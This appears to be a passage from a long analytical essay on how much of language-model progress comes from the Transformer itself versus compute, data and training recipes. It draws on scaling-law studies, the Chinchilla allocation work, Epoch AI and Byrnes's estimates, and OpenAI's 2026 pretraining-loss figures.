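When two models share an exponent p, the worse one can match the better one by training on a fixed multiple of the data. That multiple is the ratio of their α values raised to the power 1/p. α is 2.011 for the hybrid and 1.969 for the standard Transformer, so the hybrid needs only about 8% more data to reach any given loss, as long as data is the bottleneck.

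This is weaker evidence against a steeper Transformer curve than it first seems. The hybrid processes the source sentence with attention and uses its LSTM only to generate the translation, which is usually short. Bansal and colleagues also imposed a common exponent and checked that it fitted well, so α and c could have hidden a small difference in slope. They caution that the result might not hold for very different architectures.

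The bigger problem is that these exponents are for data, and two designs with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents. More compute also allows for more parameters, and one design may make better use of them. In the Chinchilla formula, for example, lowering the parameter exponent from 0.34 to 0.18 while keeping the data exponent fixed would lower the compute exponent from 0.154 to about 0.11. That 28% drop is the same as the drop from Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer to their LSTM.

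The translation results hint that architecture can affect the returns to compute. The fitted law predicts that, with unlimited data, the Transformer's loss would level off at 0.87 and the hybrid's at 0.97, although the two models are the same size. The hybrid's LSTM decoder seems to limit what the model can do with its parameters more than what it learns from each sentence. The Baidu results contain a smaller hint. The best size for a four-layer LSTM grew faster with the amount of data than the best size for a two-layer one, so the deeper network would gain slightly less from extra compute, even though the two have the same data exponent.

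A recent theory gives a reason to expect data exponents to stay the same. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a model is given more of the preceding text, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. Weaker correlations take more data to detect, so a model trained on more data can use tokens from further back. The predicted exponent matched measured learning curves without any adjustment.

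The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to exploit any correlation that the data is sufficient to reveal. A Transformer can do this across its whole context, but an LSTM cannot use a token it has already discarded, and tests by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that LSTMs discard relevant tokens within a context of 1,024 tokens. The theory is therefore compatible with a flatter curve for LSTMs on long texts.

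### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM in the experiments took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, by the rule C ≈ 6ND. At a gain of 352, an LSTM would need about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOPs, which is 35 million times the compute of that largest LSTM. The curve fitting starts at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and the measurements extend little more than a factor of ten beyond that.

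Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total of 3,360 depends on the difference between the exponents by making that difference 25% smaller and 25% larger, a change of less than 0.007 in either direction. Each curve is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and changing its exponent tilts the line, so the result depends on which point is held fixed. When they fixed the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they fixed the coefficient, which pivots the line at a budget of one FLOP, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range is too pessimistic because the tilted lines no longer match the losses measured in the experiments.

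The statistical error is small by comparison, at most 0.001 in each exponent, and changing the assumed irreducible loss makes little difference. Tuning is a more serious concern. Turning off dropout lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take eight times the compute, which is about as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at the easier threshold.

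A smaller improvement would remove the difference in slope if it helped only the large models. If better settings lowered the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁷ FLOPs by 0.17 and left its loss at 10¹⁶ unchanged, both designs would have the same exponent. The learning-rate search makes such an error less likely, but the learning rate is only one setting. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could change how LSTMs scale, and note that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers. They also cite plain gradient descent, which had a reputation for training Transformers badly until another team found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam.

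The short texts probably bias the result in the other direction. LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, and sequences of 128 tokens have few of those, so longer texts might have widened the gap. But the LSTM's training signal, unlike the Transformer's, travelled back only 32 tokens at a time, which made it harder for the LSTM to learn connections between distant words.

The choice of a one-layer LSTM matters more as the budget grows. The widest LSTM represents each of 50,257 tokens with 384 numbers, which takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent layer has only 1.2 million, while the widest Transformer has about 16 million in its layers. Extra compute for this LSTM therefore goes mostly into longer token vectors. That may be the best use of compute at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, where a second layer didn't help, but few developers with 10²⁴ FLOPs would build a one-layer network.

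Larger experiments with better-equipped recurrent networks show a much smaller gap than Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict. In the 2024 comparison by Pöppel and colleagues, the perplexity gap between the 12-head LSTM and the Transformer corresponds to a loss difference of 0.22. The curves predict a difference of about 0.6 for the same budget, about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The two studies used different texts, so their losses are only roughly comparable. In translation, at similar budgets, the recurrent RNMT+ performed at least as well as the Transformer, though it also used attention.

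The Transformer's advantage over the plain LSTM of 2017 therefore probably grows with compute. Both the speech and text experiments support this, and the loss on later tokens suggests a mechanism. The factor of 352 is much less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It also applies to a network without the feed-forward layers and residual connections that a recurrent design can use. Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants from after 2018, such as xLSTM, so their curves can't show how much of the difference in slope comes from recurrence itself.

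## How did the Transformer change the value of more data?

Experiments that compare model designs usually train them on the same text, but elsewhere the amount of training text grew enormously after 2017. More text is worth collecting only if a developer can train on it in a reasonable time and the model keeps improving with more of it.

The Transformer shortened training time. At the speeds Pöppel and colleagues measured in 2024, eight chips could process 124 billion tokens a day with a Transformer and 61 billion with an LSTM of similar size.

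Whether the model keeps improving depends largely on its size. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers on fixed collections of text until the loss on new text stopped falling, and fitted

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N is the number of parameters without embeddings, D is the size of the collection in tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. By this formula, enlarging the collection from 2.3 billion to 23 billion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.02 for a model with 10 million parameters, but by 0.25 for one with a billion. (The Chinchilla formula has no such interaction, but it describes a single pass through fresh text.)

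Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that LSTMs also improve steadily with more text. The Transformer therefore raised the value of data mostly by making big models and long training runs practical.

### From ELMo to GPT-3

Until 2018, developers usually trained a new language system for each task on examples that people had labelled. Pretraining replaced much of that work. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, which needs no labels, and developers then adapt it to the task.

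The early successes of language-model pretraining used LSTMs. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained a three-layer LSTM called ULMFiT on 103 million words of Wikipedia. On most of the six classification tasks they tested, it made 18% to 24% fewer errors than the best earlier systems. With only 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many.

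Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built ELMo from LSTMs that read text in both directions. They added its internal vectors to existing systems for six tasks and set a new record on each. Compute already limited the design, so the team halved the widths of a stronger LSTM to keep ELMo practical to use. ELMo's perplexity was 39.7, compared with 30.0 for the stronger model.

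Transformers became dominant within the year. OpenAI's first GPT was a 12-layer Transformer decoder (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). At Google, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) dropped the causal mask and trained BERT to fill in hidden words, so that every layer could use the text on both sides. BERT set records on eleven tasks.

| Model | Design | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
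| ULMFiT, 2018 | LSTM | 20 to 30 million, without embeddings | 0.1 billion words |
| ELMo, 2018 | LSTM | 94 million | 0.8 billion words, 10 passes |
| GPT-1, 2018 | Transformer | 117 million | 0.8 billion words |
| BERT (large), 2018 | Transformer | 340 million | 3.3 billion words |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Transformer | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes, about 9.5 billion tokens |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Transformer | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens |

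The ULMFiT figure follows from the widths of its layers. The size of GPT-2's dataset comes from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Its token count assumes the same ratio of tokens to gigabytes as in an extended version of the dataset, which had 22.9 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes. The GPT-3 figures are from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

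Design, size and text all changed together in this sequence, so it can't show what the Transformer contributed. In August 2018, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reported a controlled comparison in which a Transformer was trained on the same sentences as ELMo. The Transformer's perplexity was 40.7, slightly worse than the LSTM's 39.7, and it did slightly worse on all four test tasks. But it had only 56 million parameters, and its main layers ran three to five times as fast. Peters, Neumann and colleagues noted that faster designs would allow training on larger collections of text.

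That speed comparison overstates the Transformer's advantage because the LSTM's code was not well optimised, and it measured the speed of running trained models rather than training them. Even so, the result suggests that the new design did not improve accuracy on under a billion words of separate sentences. Accuracy improved once developers used the extra speed to train larger models on more text, including long documents.

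### Parameters or tokens?

From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew 117-fold but the text, measured in gigabytes, only 14-fold. This fitted the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who reported in January 2020 that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By these estimates, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping well before the models had learned all they could.

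Many developers followed this approach. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even fewer tokens.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that existing large language models had too many parameters for their compute budgets. They estimated the best way to divide compute between model size and training data using three methods, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

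They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. At small budgets, this error favoured small models with longer runs, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did. Most of the earlier models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

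Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, a larger model trained with the same compute budget but on less text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, since Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, and its larger dataset may have contained more of the test material. But other teams have since replicated the equal split, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

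### One budget, three allocations

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They convert the 2020 advice into N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. For that budget, the table uses the Chinchilla formula to compare the 2020 allocation with the usual 20 tokens per parameter and with the formula's own optimum.

| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
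|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.094 | 0.433 | 2.216 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 10.4 billion | 208 billion | 0.160 | 0.278 | 2.128 |
| Formula's optimum | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.195 | 0.236 | 2.121 |

The Kaplan allocation makes the model so large that its limited size adds little to the loss, but trains it on too little text. The best allocation would reach the same loss of 2.216 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so correcting the split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters much less, since using 20 rather than the formula's 64 wastes only about a tenth of the compute.

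The correction helps more at larger budgets because the 2020 advice leaves models increasingly short of text. Under that advice, the loss from limited size falls as C^−0.248, while the loss from limited data falls only as C^−0.076. At the optimum, both fall as C^−0.154. The two allocations perform almost equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but the formula gives a gain of 1.8 at 10²¹ FLOPs, 7 at 10²³ and 18 at 10²⁴. The improvement needs no new architecture and leaves the true scaling exponent unchanged.

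Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know how closely developers followed the Kaplan rule. GPT-3 didn't follow it strictly. At GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, their version of the rule called for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the same formula, the best allocation could have matched the real GPT-3 with a third of its compute, while a model that followed the rule exactly would have used 11 times as much compute as it needed.

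Correcting the split of compute between model size and training data made large collections of text far more valuable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, 70 times as many as GPT-3. The Transformer contributed indirectly, by making compute budgets of this size usable. The wrong split wasted a lot of compute only at such budgets.

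### Built-in assumptions and images

Images help separate the value of data from the Transformer's speed advantage, because convolutional networks, the older design, also train in parallel. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A Transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

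*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts each image into square patches and treats them as tokens. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The paper compared this model with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, after pretraining both on datasets of increasing size.

Vision Transformers trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. When trained on 303 million images from JFT, a private Google dataset, they overtook the ResNets. The best Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the best ResNet, and used about a quarter of the chip time. In a more controlled comparison on JFT, Vision Transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same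 accuracy.

The team also trained on random subsets of JFT, using the same settings for each. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. Built-in assumptions thus substitute for data when it is scarce, and lose their value as it becomes plentiful. Similarly, adding a convolutional network in front of the Transformer improved accuracy at small compute budgets but not at large ones.

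Later experiments showed that convolutional networks can also exploit very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design choices from the previous decade into a purely convolutional network that competed with the leading Vision Transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained another convolutional family, NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*.

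| Model | Pretraining, core-hours on TPU-v4 chips | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 (Transformer) | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 (Transformer) | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (Transformer) | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model, and that earlier studies often used weak convolutional baselines. Their own comparison is also limited, because the Transformer results came from other teams, which used a slightly smaller version of the dataset, and because the NFNets were tuned for TPU-v4 chips and run less well on others.

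The image results therefore support the idea that a design with fewer built-in assumptions gains more from extra data, but they also show that a well-designed alternative that also trains in parallel can match it. This makes it less likely that the Transformer succeeded with text because of a unique ability to learn from data. LSTMs, unlike convolutional networks, were limited by slow sequential training and a fixed-size memory.

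### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Studies of algorithmic progress often define it as whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute. In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this definition hides the contribution of better data. Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Millidge credited Qwen3's larger dataset, which also contained much more text resembling benchmark tasks. Millidge based the argument mainly on experience in the field and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

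The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. They took model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A recipe covers the architecture, the training algorithm and settings such as the learning-rate schedule. They crossed the recipes with public datasets from the same years, from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's dataset, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

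At each compute budget, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they looked for the best split between parameters and tokens. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

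Separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores across all combinations of the two at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so better data helped old and new recipes alike. But the two compute factors don't simply multiply. Their product is 44, while Patel and Han report a combined rate of 1.57 per year for both changes, which compounds to only about 15 over six years.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the two datasets differently. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but had a lower loss on held-out text.

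Every recipe in the experiment already used a Transformer, so the factor of 3.7 measures refinements made after the switch from LSTMs. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the gain from the switch itself, and it doesn't conflict with the claim by Gundlach and colleagues that the Transformer accounts for most of the progress they could explain. Their account starts from the LSTM and measures loss on one dataset, so it leaves out gains from better data by design. They cite work in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, but add that newer ones such as UltraFineWeb could matter more.

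The balance may also change with scale. GPT-3 used over 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can absorb more mediocre text, and filtering too strictly would force it to train on the same pages many times.

They also think work on models mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by preventing unstable training and easing limits on memory and bandwidth. This benefit is hard to measure in runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, because most of these problems appear only at much larger scales. Some instability did appear even in these smaller runs, with sudden gradient spikes when they trained their version of the GPT-3 recipe on the Pile.

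## Did the Transformer break the trend of algorithmic progress?

Algorithmic progress could come from many small inventions, each worth a few per cent, or from a few large ones, years apart. Both patterns could produce the same total gain, but they should look different on a plot of efficiency against time, and they support different forecasts.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). About 13 improvements of 1.2x compound to 10x.

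### The eight-month trend

The usual evidence for steady progress is the halving time that Ho and colleagues fitted to published language models. Their preferred equation gives 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), and their ten best equations together give 7.8 months (interval 1.5 to 17.6). The preferred equation uses the same rate of progress for every year.

Ho and colleagues tested for a change in the pace of algorithmic progress by allowing one rate before the start of a chosen year and another after it, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that the test has too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one.

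There are three reasons to doubt that the 2017 result reflects the Transformer. The dataset has few models from before 2017, so the earlier rate of progress is poorly known. A real change in 2017 should also have shown up to some extent with cutoffs at 2016 and 2018, since most models stay on the same side of the cutoff. And the earliest decoder-only Transformer in the data dates from 2018.

The test is also poor at detecting a one-off gain, because it compares rates. Suppose the halving time was always 8.4 months, apart from a sudden 7.2-fold gain in late 2018, and the models are evenly spaced in time. A line fitted to the models from 2017 to 2023 would then give a halving time of about 6.4 months. That difference is small next to the uncertainty in the overall rate, and splitting the data increases the uncertainty. With a 2020 cutoff, the same gain would fall in the earlier period and make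 progress seem to slow down.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate of progress without any Transformers, which left them with about half the data. They got a halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means algorithms were getting worse, so they could not establish that there had been progress.

They argued from the test that if the Transformer had been the pivotal invention and later ones had mattered less, progress should have slowed after 2018, but it seems to have sped up slightly. That argument holds only if the Transformer's whole gain came at the start.

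### One invention, years of measured progress

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they could explain to the Transformer. Growing compute budgets can reconcile that large share with a smooth trend, though the two seem to conflict.

Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and that above this budget the new design's gain over the old one grows as the cube root of its compute, roughly as in the fitted curves for Transformers and LSTMs. A developer switches to the new design at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then quadruples the compute budget every year and changes nothing else.

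| Years after the switch | Developer's budget (FLOPs) | Compute the old design would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²² | 10 |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6.6 × 10²² | 16 |

Efficiency relative to the old design rises 59% a year, which is a halving time of 18 months. The switch produces no jump, because the two designs are equally good at the budget where it happens. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would see no gain in any year.

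In a similar example from Byrnes, the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025, which looks like progress of 39% a year (Byrnes says 50%). Later Transformers were generally trained with more compute, so this effect can easily look like progress over time in a fit that gives every design the same exponents.

Measured progress in the table is smooth only because the budget grows smoothly. If the budget doubled one year and grew eightfold the next, measured progress would be 26% and then 100%. Progress from many independent inventions should depend much less on how fast budgets grow, so comparing periods of fast and slow compute growth is one way to tell the two histories apart.

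Epoch AI calculates that the improvements in the first version of the Gundlach study amount to a 2.23-fold efficiency gain per year at 10²³ FLOPs. This is equivalent to a halving time of 10.4 months, well inside the interval that Ho and colleagues found. But the calculation relies on the same long extrapolation as the rest of the Gundlach study.

Epoch AI also points out that models continued to improve during a recent year in which training compute grew little, which the steeper curve can't explain. It thinks better data is the more likely cause. Including post-training, it guesses that efficiency now improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A rate of 10 would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Epoch AI finds it hard to see how design changes alone could account for that.

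### Different labs, different software

Many estimates of the trend treat all developers at a given date as equally skilled. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could badly distort the results in either direction. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's objection means progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates. A ninefold slowdown would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

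For example, one lab might reach a certain score with 10²⁴ FLOPs, and another might reach it a year later with 10²³. If the second lab's software was already three times as efficient as the first lab's when the year began, it improved by only a factor of about 3.3 during the year, rather than tenfold.

Such errors don't average out if compute and software quality are correlated across labs. Labs with small compute budgets and unusually good software make progress look too fast, because they reach old scores with very little compute. If the labs with the most compute also have the best software, a statistical fit attributes some of their software gains to compute and underestimates progress over time.

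Compute and algorithms improved together across the field, which makes their effects hard to separate, even at the switch to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues compared a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 Transformer. Using their main equation, which has no separate term for the Transformer, they attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and 21% to better algorithms.

That split assumes someone could have trained an LSTM of the same size just as well. If the Transformer was what made the larger model practical, part of the 79% should be credited to the Transformer too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their sevenfold estimate could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

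### What Byrnes thinks the trend contains

Byrnes, who admits to no experience training language models, divides the progress into five parts. The table gives Byrnes's rough judgement of each.

| Source of progress | Examples | Size, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| The learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts layers, better training algorithms | Very large for the Transformer, then less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the 2022 correction of model sizes |
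| Longer contexts | Sharing keys and values among heads | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version and 3-fold after some months of work, with a ceiling |
| Data | Text written by experts, training on a stronger model's outputs | Important for benchmarks, but no figure |
| New abilities | Step-by-step reasoning, images, use of tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

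The first row amounts to about 30% a year since 2018, far below the rates in most published estimates. Byrnes argues that hardware tuning can't make up the difference for long, because no chip can run above 100% utilisation and no number can be stored in less than one bit.

Hardware tuning can also lead to double counting. Suppose a company adds chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although utilisation has only returned to its old level and the extra chips already count as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects this partly explains Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain every year.

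As a check, Byrnes takes nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. That is a factor of 600 in seven years, or a halving in cost every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it could break down as follows:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 8 from better data
- 5 from improvements to the learning algorithm
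- 2.5 from tuning for the hardware

A fivefold gain over seven years corresponds to a halving time of three years, so the overall trend could be fast even if algorithms contributed only a little. But Byrnes chose the four factors so that their product would be 600, and other combinations would fit equally well.

A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that Byrnes's estimate of the gain from algorithms is too low. It estimates that Muon, a newer alternative to the Adam training algorithm, gives about a twofold gain by itself. It also compares families of models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, and finds a gain of more than tenfold without synthetic data or training on a stronger model's outputs. Better selection of ordinary web text could explain some of that gain, so the comparison is weaker evidence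 against Byrnes's figure than the Muon result is.

If Byrnes is roughly right, small inventions in the learning algorithm have continued at a moderate pace since 2018, and the Transformer clearly stands out from them. The fast measured trend would then come mostly from growing budgets, better data and hardware tuning.

### Sudden or gradual progress

The size of the Transformer's departure from the trend is relevant to a longer-running dispute over whether AI is likely to become far more capable suddenly or gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, debated this in 2021. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, because many people compete to solve any valuable problem and a breakthrough usually has slightly worse predecessors. Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps, and thought that smooth trends are of little use for predicting when important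 new abilities will appear.

Both sides can find support in the Transformer's history. The Transformer was a single identifiable design, and it displaced the LSTM within a few years. But earlier models already used attention, and when Peters and colleagues trained a Transformer on ELMo's data in 2018, it predicted text slightly worse than the LSTM did.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed the history of technology for sudden jumps, or discontinuities, measuring each by how many years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same advance. It looked for jumps of at least ten years. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at nearly two years of progress, far short of that threshold.

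The estimated gain and the trend are both uncertain. The table converts several estimates of the gain into years of progress, assuming that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. The last column gives the pre-2017 halving time at which the same gain would equal ten years of progress.

| Estimate of the Transformer's gain | Years of progress at 8.4 months per halving | Earlier halving time needed for a ten-year jump |
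|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (Ho and colleagues, low end) | 1.2 | 70 months |
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues, central) | 2.0 | 42 months |
| 45.7 (Ho and colleagues, high end) | 3.9 | 22 months |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 4.4 | 19 months |

None of the estimates amounts to ten years of progress at the average rate. But that average covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the Transformer, while AI Impacts' definition uses the rate before the jump. If progress was much slower before 2017, as the change-of-pace test weakly suggests, the largest estimate could reach ten years. The central estimate would reach it only if algorithmic efficiency had taken at least three and a half years to double before 2017.

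This kind of measure also misses an invention that steepens the curve. In the worked example above, the new design would score zero years on the day of the switch, although it would provide a 16-fold gain six years later.

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are a useful comparison because their arrival did coincide with a visible speed-up in progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception is a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

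*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar doubling of pace in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same method on a large scale later. If so, the date of a break in the industry's trend depends on which company leads. The Transformer also reached different groups at different times, which would blur its effect in a dataset that pools those groups.

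Byrnes argues that researchers found an efficient way to train Transformers fairly quickly, and that later work on the learning algorithm added comparatively little. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Christiano, but uses it to argue for a sudden change. If a different kind of AI replaces language models, researchers could get close to its limits quickly too. Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

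### The fall in OpenAI's losses

The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, which cover 13 models starting with GPT-3.5, show a much sharper break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

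That is more years of progress at the prior trend than the central estimate for the Transformer. But the two figures measure different things, because Ho and colleagues tried to separate algorithms from compute, while OpenAI's losses reflect algorithms, compute and data together.

The earlier period was also unusually slow. Most of its improvement came at the start, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had a loss of about 0.91. Two years after GPT-4, o3's loss was still 0.902, according to IT之家, though the larger GPT-4.5 had reached 0.876. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

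One reason for the plateau is that OpenAI had stopped increasing pretraining compute at its old pace. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI estimates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer. Loss also barely differed between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to IT之家, although Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140 across the three.

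Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, the loss per token goes up, which would hide some progress and make the plateau look flatter than it was. The change of tokenizer would not explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test data is small.

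Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test data with the same tokenizer.

Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes in a research note that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss does not capture that skill because it measures the prediction of one token at a time.

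Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki does not name any single invention behind the fall.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, offers a fuller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers continued to find improvements. Around March 2026 it finished a model with the code name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat.

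In the worked example, a single invention looked like years of steady progress because budgets grew steadily. If gw is right, the break in the trend was the reverse: many ordinary improvements looked like one sudden advance because OpenAI put them to use at the same time.

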